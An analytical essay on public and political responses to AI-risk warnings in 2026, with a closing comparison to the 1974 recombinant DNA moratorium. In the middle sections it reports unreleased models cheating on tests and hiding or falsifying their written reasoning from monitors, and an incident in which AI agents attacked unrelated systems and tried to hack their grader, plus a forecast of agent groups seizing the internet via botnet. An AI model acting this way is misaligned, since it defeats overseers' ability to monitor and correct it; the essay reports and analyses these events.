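It is hard to find a named sceptic who publicly changed sides because of this evidence. Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the institute's results backed up Anthropic's claims, but he had already thought the restriction necessary. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described the Firefox figures as important data in a debate about whether Anthropic was building hype. The figures gave both sides of that debate something specific to argue about.

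The case of curl, a program that huge numbers of devices use to transfer data, shows that a sceptic's view might change little even after months of checking. In May, after Mythos had found a flaw in curl, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". In the autumn curl joined a free Anthropic scanning service, which may or may not use a Mythos model. The service reported 45 security flaws at once. In November, Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers had confirmed five of them and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Curl's developers have spent decades hunting for its flaws, so Anthropic might get better results with less well-maintained software.

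Some commentators accepted the warning without independent evidence. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving faster than anticipated, "at least in this area", and that criminals might soon be able to hack any major infrastructure. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, quotes the passage as an example of alarm in major news outlets, then questions it. Friedman's mention of superintelligence suggests that a warning about hacking can influence how people think about more distant dangers, even when the company that issued it says catastrophic risks are low.

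Officials also acted before the outside test results came in. Within hours of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in bank executives to warn them. The Bank of Canada met lenders the next day. The UK institute's results came about a week later, and Mozilla's a week after that. Anthropic had briefed American officials privately in March, so they may have seen evidence the public had not. They may also have thought even a small chance of an attack on the banks justified a meeting. Several large banks then took the claim seriously enough to test Mythos themselves. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access. The restriction seems to have helped the company's reputation, at least among these officials.

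The strongest official reaction came in June, after the public release, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed that someone had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that the flaws this method exposed were minor and could be found by other public models. Anthropic was now accusing the government of exaggerating a danger, as critics had earlier accused Anthropic of doing. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (notice quoted in Willison, 2026).

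The order shows that some officials treated the danger as real, but not why they did. The letter gave no details, and the Pentagon had earlier blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute. The episode slightly weakens the marketing theory, since a company that persuades a government that its product is dangerous may lose the right to sell it.

Polls provide very little evidence of how the public reacted. YouGov's spring 2026 poll on extinction came just before the announcement, but the leak had already made news by then, and the next published figures came in September, after many other events. The announcement fell between the two waves of the Annenberg panel, but so did Fable's release and the government's order, so the panel can't isolate the effect of withholding Mythos.

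### Models that may never be released

On 24 November 2026 Axios published a more alarming story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

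They feared loss of control, which is much closer to catastrophic risk than criminal hacking. Developers train these models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on those tests. Researchers also used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

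Neither company denied the story. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In their replies, neither company committed to withholding any particular model permanently. The public therefore saw mainly a report of a disagreement, with one modest delay as the visible precaution.

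The next day, the Chinese business outlet Yicai asked whether this was a warning or marketing. Its article *"模型太强而不敢发布"？* (roughly, "Models too powerful to release?"; 刘, 2026) noted that some of the public saw the story as more boasting by AI companies. It suggested that more openness about research might do more to rebuild trust than constant warnings.

The story would be an odd boast, because the employees it describes feared that their own executives would put profit ahead of safety. But the sources were anonymous, so readers could not see what any of them risked by talking. Investors could also take the story as a sign of how far ahead the company is, even though the company might lose money if it cannot sell its best model.

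Outsiders can check that the models are very capable, because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. The claim that nobody can control the models is harder to test from outside. Mills connects unreleased models with real security incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, but a failure of control doesn't show that control is impossible. The proof is also almost no evidence of whether the system that found it would deceive its developers. This gap between what outsiders can check and what they are told was smaller with Mythos, because the institute measured the same skill that made the model dangerous.

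### Withdrawals after visible harm

Companies have also withdrawn AI products after users saw what was wrong with them. These withdrawals are a useful comparison, but they were not precautionary in the sense used here because the harm was already apparent.

In November 2022 Meta released an online demo of Galactica, a model it had trained on millions of scientific papers to summarise research and write technical articles. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down after three days, though researchers could still download the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding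 someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to undo the update three days after releasing it. It later admitted that some testers had felt something was off, but that it had released the update because other tests, including ones with users, looked good.

Critics called Meta careless and asked how OpenAI had missed the problem. Hardly anyone suspected either company of advertising its own power, probably because a tendency to flatter people is a poor advertisement for a model. Users could also see the fault for themselves and did not have to infer it from the company's behaviour. A withdrawal after visible harm therefore probably draws less suspicion about motives than holding a model back before release, although no poll seems to have compared the two. Any trust gained this way has to be weighed against what the company lost by releasing a faulty product.

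Neither withdrawal is much evidence about catastrophic risk. The GPT-4o episode showed that a developer can unintentionally change a model's behaviour and fail to notice before hundreds of millions of people are using it. But a sceptic could instead conclude that companies can wait for problems to appear and fix them within days. That works for flattery and fake articles, but nobody could undo a release that caused human extinction, so evidence of that danger would have to come from tests beforehand. The UK institute was able to build a fake company network and watch Mythos attack it. It is much harder to build a convincing test of whether people would lose control of a model, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

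## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

The warnings of September 2026 were mainly about loss of control, which is much harder to test for than hacking. Within five days, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rival companies agreed. Pollsters began asking about it the next day, and American politicians had to take a position seven weeks before the midterm elections.

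### Five days in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and thought neither was developing AI responsibly. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

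The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That count can include repeat views by the same person, and it doesn't show how many viewers were persuaded, but no earlier resignation over AI had spread this widely. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out that others had said much the same thing before.

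Coxon also told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes his resignation an unusually good costly signal. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and someone who thought the danger was invented could have collected the shares in November and then resigned. But he gave that interview on the Wednesday, when the post had already spread worldwide. Most early readers could not have known what he had given up, so the post's spread is weak evidence of whether sacrifices persuade people.

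Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed work. The response times come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

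Not all of these were changes of mind. Berkowitz describes Musk as having stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the pause letter in 2023. Altman and Hassabis signed that year's statement on extinction, which did not ask anyone to slow down, so they went further this time. Amodei also signed the statement, and his is the clearest change of position, because he explained in the essay why he had not wanted a slowdown before and now did.

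### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If nobody controlled this process, it could outrun people's ability to understand the systems it produced.

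His other reason was an incident that summer involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the group tried to hack the program that was grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei argued that a more capable group with the same inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

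He proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some of this coordination is legally difficult. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.
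3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei defined pacing as companies taking enough time to make each model safe, with the evaluators confirming that they had. Companies would not have to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He also wrote that the 2023 idea of a pause had made "little sense back then". The models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. People who signed the 2023 letter can fairly reply that they also wanted time to develop shared rules and a pause that outsiders could verify. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies complained in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026)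 that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field. Three years of work on those tools might have been useful even if the models of 2023 were not worth studying.

The essay may undermine later warnings because it contains a dated forecast. If no group of AI agents is able to take over the internet by September 2027, critics could call the essay a false alarm. Amodei wrote only that he worried such a group "could be capable" of it, so an uneventful year would not strictly prove him wrong, and it might be the result of safety work done in the meantime. But most people remember the headline and forget such qualifications, which OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 also included.

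### What the companies gave up

Anthropic promised to carry out the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators had begun work by November. Their presence reduces the company's secrecy and might expose something embarrassing, but it does not by itself slow the company down.

In Berkowitz's account, none of the statements of 12 September named a specific model or training run that would be delayed or stopped. He added that it was unclear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do the necessary work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the plan more practical, but it also makes an endorsement less informative about what an executive believes. If every company slows down together, none of them loses ground, so an executive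 who privately thought the danger was exaggerated could endorse the plan almost as readily as one who was frightened.

OpenAI announced the most expensive decision of the day. Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But he said so in an interview with Fortune on the Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was not responding to it unless he had seen it early. The delay also did not leave OpenAI short of money. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that by the end of the month it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

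On 29 September OpenAI launched products that made its AI more persistent and independent. While Altman was speaking at the launch, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Within three weeks of Altman's endorsement, anyone who had taken it as a sign of new caution had reason to reconsider.

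Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. In its leaked prospectus, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. But the company did make the same claim to potential investors as it made to the public.

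In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily, and that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. By the end of the autumn, Anthropic had accepted more outside scrutiny and OpenAI had put off a share sale. There is much less evidence that any company had slowed its research.

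### What people told pollsters

Politico and the polling firm Public First surveyed just over 2,000 American adults from 13 to 15 September, beginning the day after Amodei's essay. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports the main result, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports many of the others. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a joint poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

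| Poll | Date in 2026 | Whom it asked | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Over 2,000 adults | 63% see at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity; 48% would pause development and 31% would continue |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans nationally | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people; Americans want to slow development but not stop it |
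| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationally | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival; 86% support independent safety standards |

The two figures about survival measure different things. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could "potentially threaten" human survival; 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. It is easy to express concern about this, because almost anything might potentially be a threat. Politico asked how large the chance was, which is closer to asking what people believe. In that poll, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and 22% thought the risk was very small or absent. But the word "could" leaves some doubt about whether those 17% expected it to happen or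 were only sure that it was possible.

Support for stopping depended heavily on the alternatives offered. Politico's respondents chose between pausing and continuing, and 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would apparently be satisfied with a slowdown, which is close to what Amodei was proposing, although on his own industry's terms.

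The AP-NORC figure is the least specific to catastrophe. People can think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who imagined self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

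### Whether the call changed belief

Neither Politico nor Quinnipiac seems to have asked its question about survival before September, so there are no earlier figures to compare with the new ones. In a YouGov poll that spring, 45% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but the question was so different from Quinnipiac's that the gap between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73% can't be used to measure how many people the September warnings alarmed.

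Quinnipiac did repeat one question, which asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% of Americans said more harm and 34% said more good, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. Between the two polls, Anthropic had withheld and then released Mythos, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and four leading developers had called for a slowdown. If these events had made people much gloomier about AI in general, the figures should have moved. But Americans could well have become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives. A similar limitation applies to a 2023 poll, which found that worry about AI in daily life had barely risen after Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement.

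Support for a pause seems to have been at least as high in 2023 as the 48% in Politico's poll. In most 2023 polls, between 49% and 69% of Americans supported one, and the lower figures came from questions that mentioned disagreement or legal enforcement. The comparison is very rough, because the wording differed and a pause would mean much more in 2026 than it did when AI meant chatbots. Still, it casts some doubt on the claim that the September warnings created a new public demand for a pause.

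Other events could also have raised public concern. The attack on Hugging Face was real and could have alarmed people on its own, and Basu calls that period the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. AI was also improving quickly, and data centers had become an issue in major election campaigns. Politico began its survey five days after Coxon's post, so even a perfect baseline from August could not have separated Coxon's effect from Amodei's.

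In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The gap was slightly wider on a pause, which 58% of Harris's voters and 44% of Trump's wanted. Even so, slightly more of Trump's voters wanted a pause than wanted to continue (40%). YouGov found a wider gap that month between liberals and conservatives, but those groups are not the same as the two candidates' voters.

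### Belief without trust

Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 73% were concerned about human survival, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. The first two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents were both concerned about survival and distrustful of the executives who had just warned about it.

People can doubt executives' character and still believe them when they say something damaging about their own product, because the admission seems to be against their interests. Hopkins (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed*, compared the call to tobacco executives asking for a warning label. The Politico result fits this explanation, since only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Landymore's conclusion that the public mostly believed AI leaders goes a little too far, because the other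 74% includes anyone who had no opinion and anyone who thought the leaders were sincere but wrong.

Distrust can also be a reason for fear, because someone who thinks reckless people run the AI companies should worry more about what those companies are building. This was Coxon's message, and a person who believed it would become both more afraid of AI and less trusting of Amodei, so that loss of trust shouldn't count as a failure of the warning. Quinnipiac asked about company leaders, but no poll seems to have asked how much people trusted Coxon or other researchers who resign.

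The question about trust is also rather vague. Someone who trusts Altman to tell the truth about danger but not to put safety ahead of money would probably answer "not so much". There is no earlier result for this question, so the 74% doesn't show whether the September call reduced trust in the leaders, which may already have been low.

Most people supported rules despite their low trust in the leaders. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and only 9% opposed them. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 60% of respondents both distrusted the leaders and supported the standards. This makes sense, because independent standards appeal most to people who do not expect companies to police themselves.

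### Salesmen, monopolists and true believers

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. On the night of 12 September 2026, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an attempt to influence the election.

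Sacks was in effect asking for a sacrifice as evidence of sincerity, which is reasonable. Slowing down alone would be strong evidence that a company was sincere, but not doing so would be much weaker evidence that it was insincere, because a sincere company might think that stopping by itself would hand the lead to less careful rivals and leave the world no safer.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere. A sincere company would slow down alone with probability 0.2, and an insincere one with probability 0.02. If the company slows down, the observer's confidence in its sincerity rises to 0.10 / 0.11, or about 91%. If it does not, confidence falls only to 0.40 / 0.89, or about 45%. Sacks said "we'll know", but a company's failure to slow down would be only weak evidence of insincerity to anyone who thinks that even frightened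 companies would rarely slow down alone.

Amodei's main competitors endorsed his essay within hours, which would be odd if he wanted to handicap them. A more plausible version of the regulatory capture charge is that all four companies would gain if expensive rules kept newcomers away from the frontier. They could afford to host teams of evaluators more easily than a small company could. An agreement among market leaders to slow down would also look very much like a cartel, whatever its purpose.

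The proposals themselves offer mixed evidence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The law would override state rules on the safety matters it covered, which would help a company that had to follow several states' rules. But Anthropic wanted the override to be narrow, leaving states free to act on subjects such as child safety and consumer protection. A company that only wanted to escape regulation would probably have asked for a broader override. Legislators can also take a good idea from a self-interested source and remove the parts that favour that source.

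A different charge is that the warnings are marketing, because frightening people attracts customers or investors. Other companies evidently disagreed. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were trying to win the public over with a more positive message about AI. It also reports that Trump allies' attacks on Amodei over his warnings worried investors just before Anthropic's share sale. The warnings could still impress some buyers by making the product sound powerful, but as advertising they were risky and clearly hurt Anthropic politically.

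Coxon fits both theories least well, because he had no shares, no longer worked for Anthropic, and attacked it by name. He could have wanted attention or been wrong about the danger, but he was not promoting the company. The July statement signed by 1,171 employees is weaker evidence against the sceptics, because many of the signers presumably owned shares.

A memo by a political adviser to Trump, which circulated in the White House later in September, also attacked Amodei by linking him to effective altruism, the charitable movement that critics had blamed for Altman's firing. The adviser portrayed the movement as a fringe group with cult-like beliefs, wrote that it "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Amodei among the people who built its network. Amodei has said that he is not a member. Some Democrats are also hostile to effective altruism. One donor who had invested in an AI company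 told Curi and Caputo that the movement's followers had crazy and dangerous beliefs.

These critics cannot all be right about Amodei, because a salesman does not believe his own warnings and a cult member does. Evidence for one accusation is therefore evidence against the other. Both still reduce trust in him, since a salesman would be dishonest and a fanatic would have poor judgement. Neither accusation addresses whether AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, which people can investigate without judging Amodei's character.

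Trump addressed the danger itself more directly. Asked about the call on 13 September, he said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", but he gave no reason for this prediction.

### The argument about China

Trump's main objection to slowing down was that China would gain an advantage. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could oppose a slowdown for the same reason, believing that a Chinese company would then build the dangerous system first.

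Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian countries limits how far democracies can slow down, and that if democracies slowed by more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He and Trump therefore differ partly over how serious the danger is and partly over how long the American lead is and whether anyone could verify that China was keeping an agreement. If the lead is only a few months, Amodei's second step by itself would gain much less time than the year or two he hoped for, and most of the benefit would depend on negotiations with China.

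The public was less concerned with the race. Slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents said competing with China should be a highly important aim of the government's AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but the Democrats had no real advantage. On AI, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

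### What Washington did

Members of Congress were already pressing for action on AI before Amodei published his essay. Senator Bernie Sanders had been calling for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI since at least 3 September. On 11 September, three days after Coxon's post and one day before the essay, legislators were asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that the industry's leaders spoke up partly because it might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, the political pressure helped cause the call as well as resulting from it.

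Coxon probably did more than Amodei to set off this activity, but the Hugging Face incident and the approaching election would have given legislators reasons to act even without Coxon. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, told Common Dreams that the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found that policymakers outside the United States gave the call a mixed reception and remained unsure how to balance safety with innovation.

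Trump's position shifted somewhat sixteen days after he dismissed the warnings, when he brought industry heads to the White House to sign an AI safety agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary.

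It is hard to infer the president's beliefs from the agreement, because he might want one either if he thought something could go wrong or if most voters did. On the same day he promised not to "stifle" AI and ordered the federal government to call it "Super Intelligence" instead. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the agreement "a start". The agreement relies on companies policing themselves, which is nearly the opposite of the independent standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported.

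The outside evaluators in the agreement resemble Amodei's first step, as Amodei later pointed out. But Anthropic had already asked for mandatory independent evaluation in June, and the phrase "pacing the frontier" came from the employees' statement in July, whose signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei's essay may have got evaluators into the agreement sooner, or given them stronger access at Anthropic. During a visit by the Chinese president in September, the White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Diplomats prepare such visits long in advance, so it would be rash to credit the essay with the hotline.

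The attacks on Amodei are the clearest backlash in any of the five AI cases. They were organised, came from people close to the president, and targeted a person who had called for caution. But the essay was not their only cause. Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration several times that year, and months earlier White House officials had advised against a meeting because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. The campaign also tried to discredit Amodei himself, and nobody has measured whether it worked. In AP-NORC's poll, taken in the week the memo became public, 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats.

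By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

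The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what Amodei had asked for, and may well be partly based on it. It differs in who would employ the evaluators, since Amodei had suggested independent organisations. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei thought a group of AI agents might become able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. None of the three proposals had become law.

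## The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research

In 1974 a group of leading American biologists promised not to do certain experiments because the results might be dangerous, and scientists around the world joined them. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides.

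### Why the biologists stopped

Worry about recombinant DNA research began in 1971, when the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher in New York, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry cancer genes into people. Berg was indignant but postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had made gene splicing much easier. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists kept ringing Berg for materials to do "some kind of horror experiment", and when he asked about the risks, he found they had not thought about them.

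The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee, whose members published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) as a letter in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold up worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this work, to write rules, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

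Signing the moratorium required a fairly large sacrifice, which made the scientists' concern more credible. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented the easier method, and David Baltimore, who set aside his own polio studies. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended the 1975 meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the scientists there were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work", so they were giving up work they badly wanted to do. They also could not be sure when they signed that their rivals would stop.

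Everyone apparently did stop. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, knew of no violation of the voluntary pause.

### Asilomar and the rules

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Donald Fredrickson, who later ran the NIH, describes the meeting day by day in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). The scientists had very little data on the risks, and the best way to get more was to do the experiments they had stopped. Some also doubted that the people proposing rules knew enough about germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked one panel which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they probably had too little experience.

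On the last evening, lawyers explained how the scientists might be liable for accidents. This made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the work to resume without such detailed restrictions.

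In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers proposed that the precautions for each experiment should match its estimated risk. These would be strict at first and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments, such as those with toxin genes, would have to wait.

An NIH committee adopted these proposals as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines set four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required ordinary good laboratory practice, while the highest, P4, required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100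 million would survive outside the laboratory.

### Alarm in Cambridge and Congress

The first press reports from Asilomar were mostly respectful. Public alarm came later, and the precautions may have contributed to it. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a special containment laboratory for genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Residents could reasonably conclude from the need for containment that something inside would be dangerous.

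The city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had suggested in the press that Harvard's scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. Vellucci had long feuded with the university and, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*, liked to threaten to turn Harvard Yard into a car park. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, an activist group critical of the research, notes that the moratorium covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. The council later extended it, and the delay lasted seven months in all.

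The council also set up a review board of local residents. According to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager rejected a proposal to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Cambridge Day describes a group that included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, none of whom had done biological research. The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under safety rules adapted from the NIH's. The council wrote the board's recommendations into law in February 1977.

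The review board is the best evidence from the period of what ordinary people believed once they had heard both sides, although it was very small and the city manager chose its members. They reached nearly the same position as the scientists at Asilomar, so the original warning evidently did not stop them from accepting that the work could be safe enough. But they wanted the rules to have legal force, so they were not simply taking the scientists' word for it.

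Congress was harder to calm. One resolution in early 1977 called recombinant DNA "potentially devastating" to Americans' health and safety and proposed fines of up to $50,000 for breaking the guidelines. A bill by Senator Edward Kennedy would have set up a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills, but none passed, though many people had assumed that at least one would. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill after scientists campaigned against it, and by then several years had passed without any sign of harm.

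Berg and the other signatories had warned about bacteria escaping from laboratories, but much of the public was worried about something else. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, finds that many people saw the research as a step towards the genetic engineering of human beings. In 1975 the *New York Times* mentioned "armies of obedient slaves". At a National Academy of Sciences meeting in March 1977, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" and unfurled a banner quoting Hitler on creating the perfect race. Evidence that the bacteria were harmless could not relieve a fear of eugenics, and the scientists had deliberately left that subject off the agenda at Asilomar.

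Americans seem not to have been polled about recombinant DNA both before and after the letter, so its effect on public belief is unknown. The nearest figures are later and more general. *Mixed views of biotech* reports that 58% of Americans in a 1980 Harris survey thought the benefits of science would outweigh the risks, compared with 62% in a survey later that decade. In the later survey, a third agreed that it would be better not to know how to alter cells genetically. Agres's *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes* cites another 1980s poll, in which 39% had never heard of genetic engineering. Since so many people had not heard of it about ten years after Asilomar, the alarm of 1976 and 1977 was probably concentrated among activists, legislators and the residents of a few university towns.

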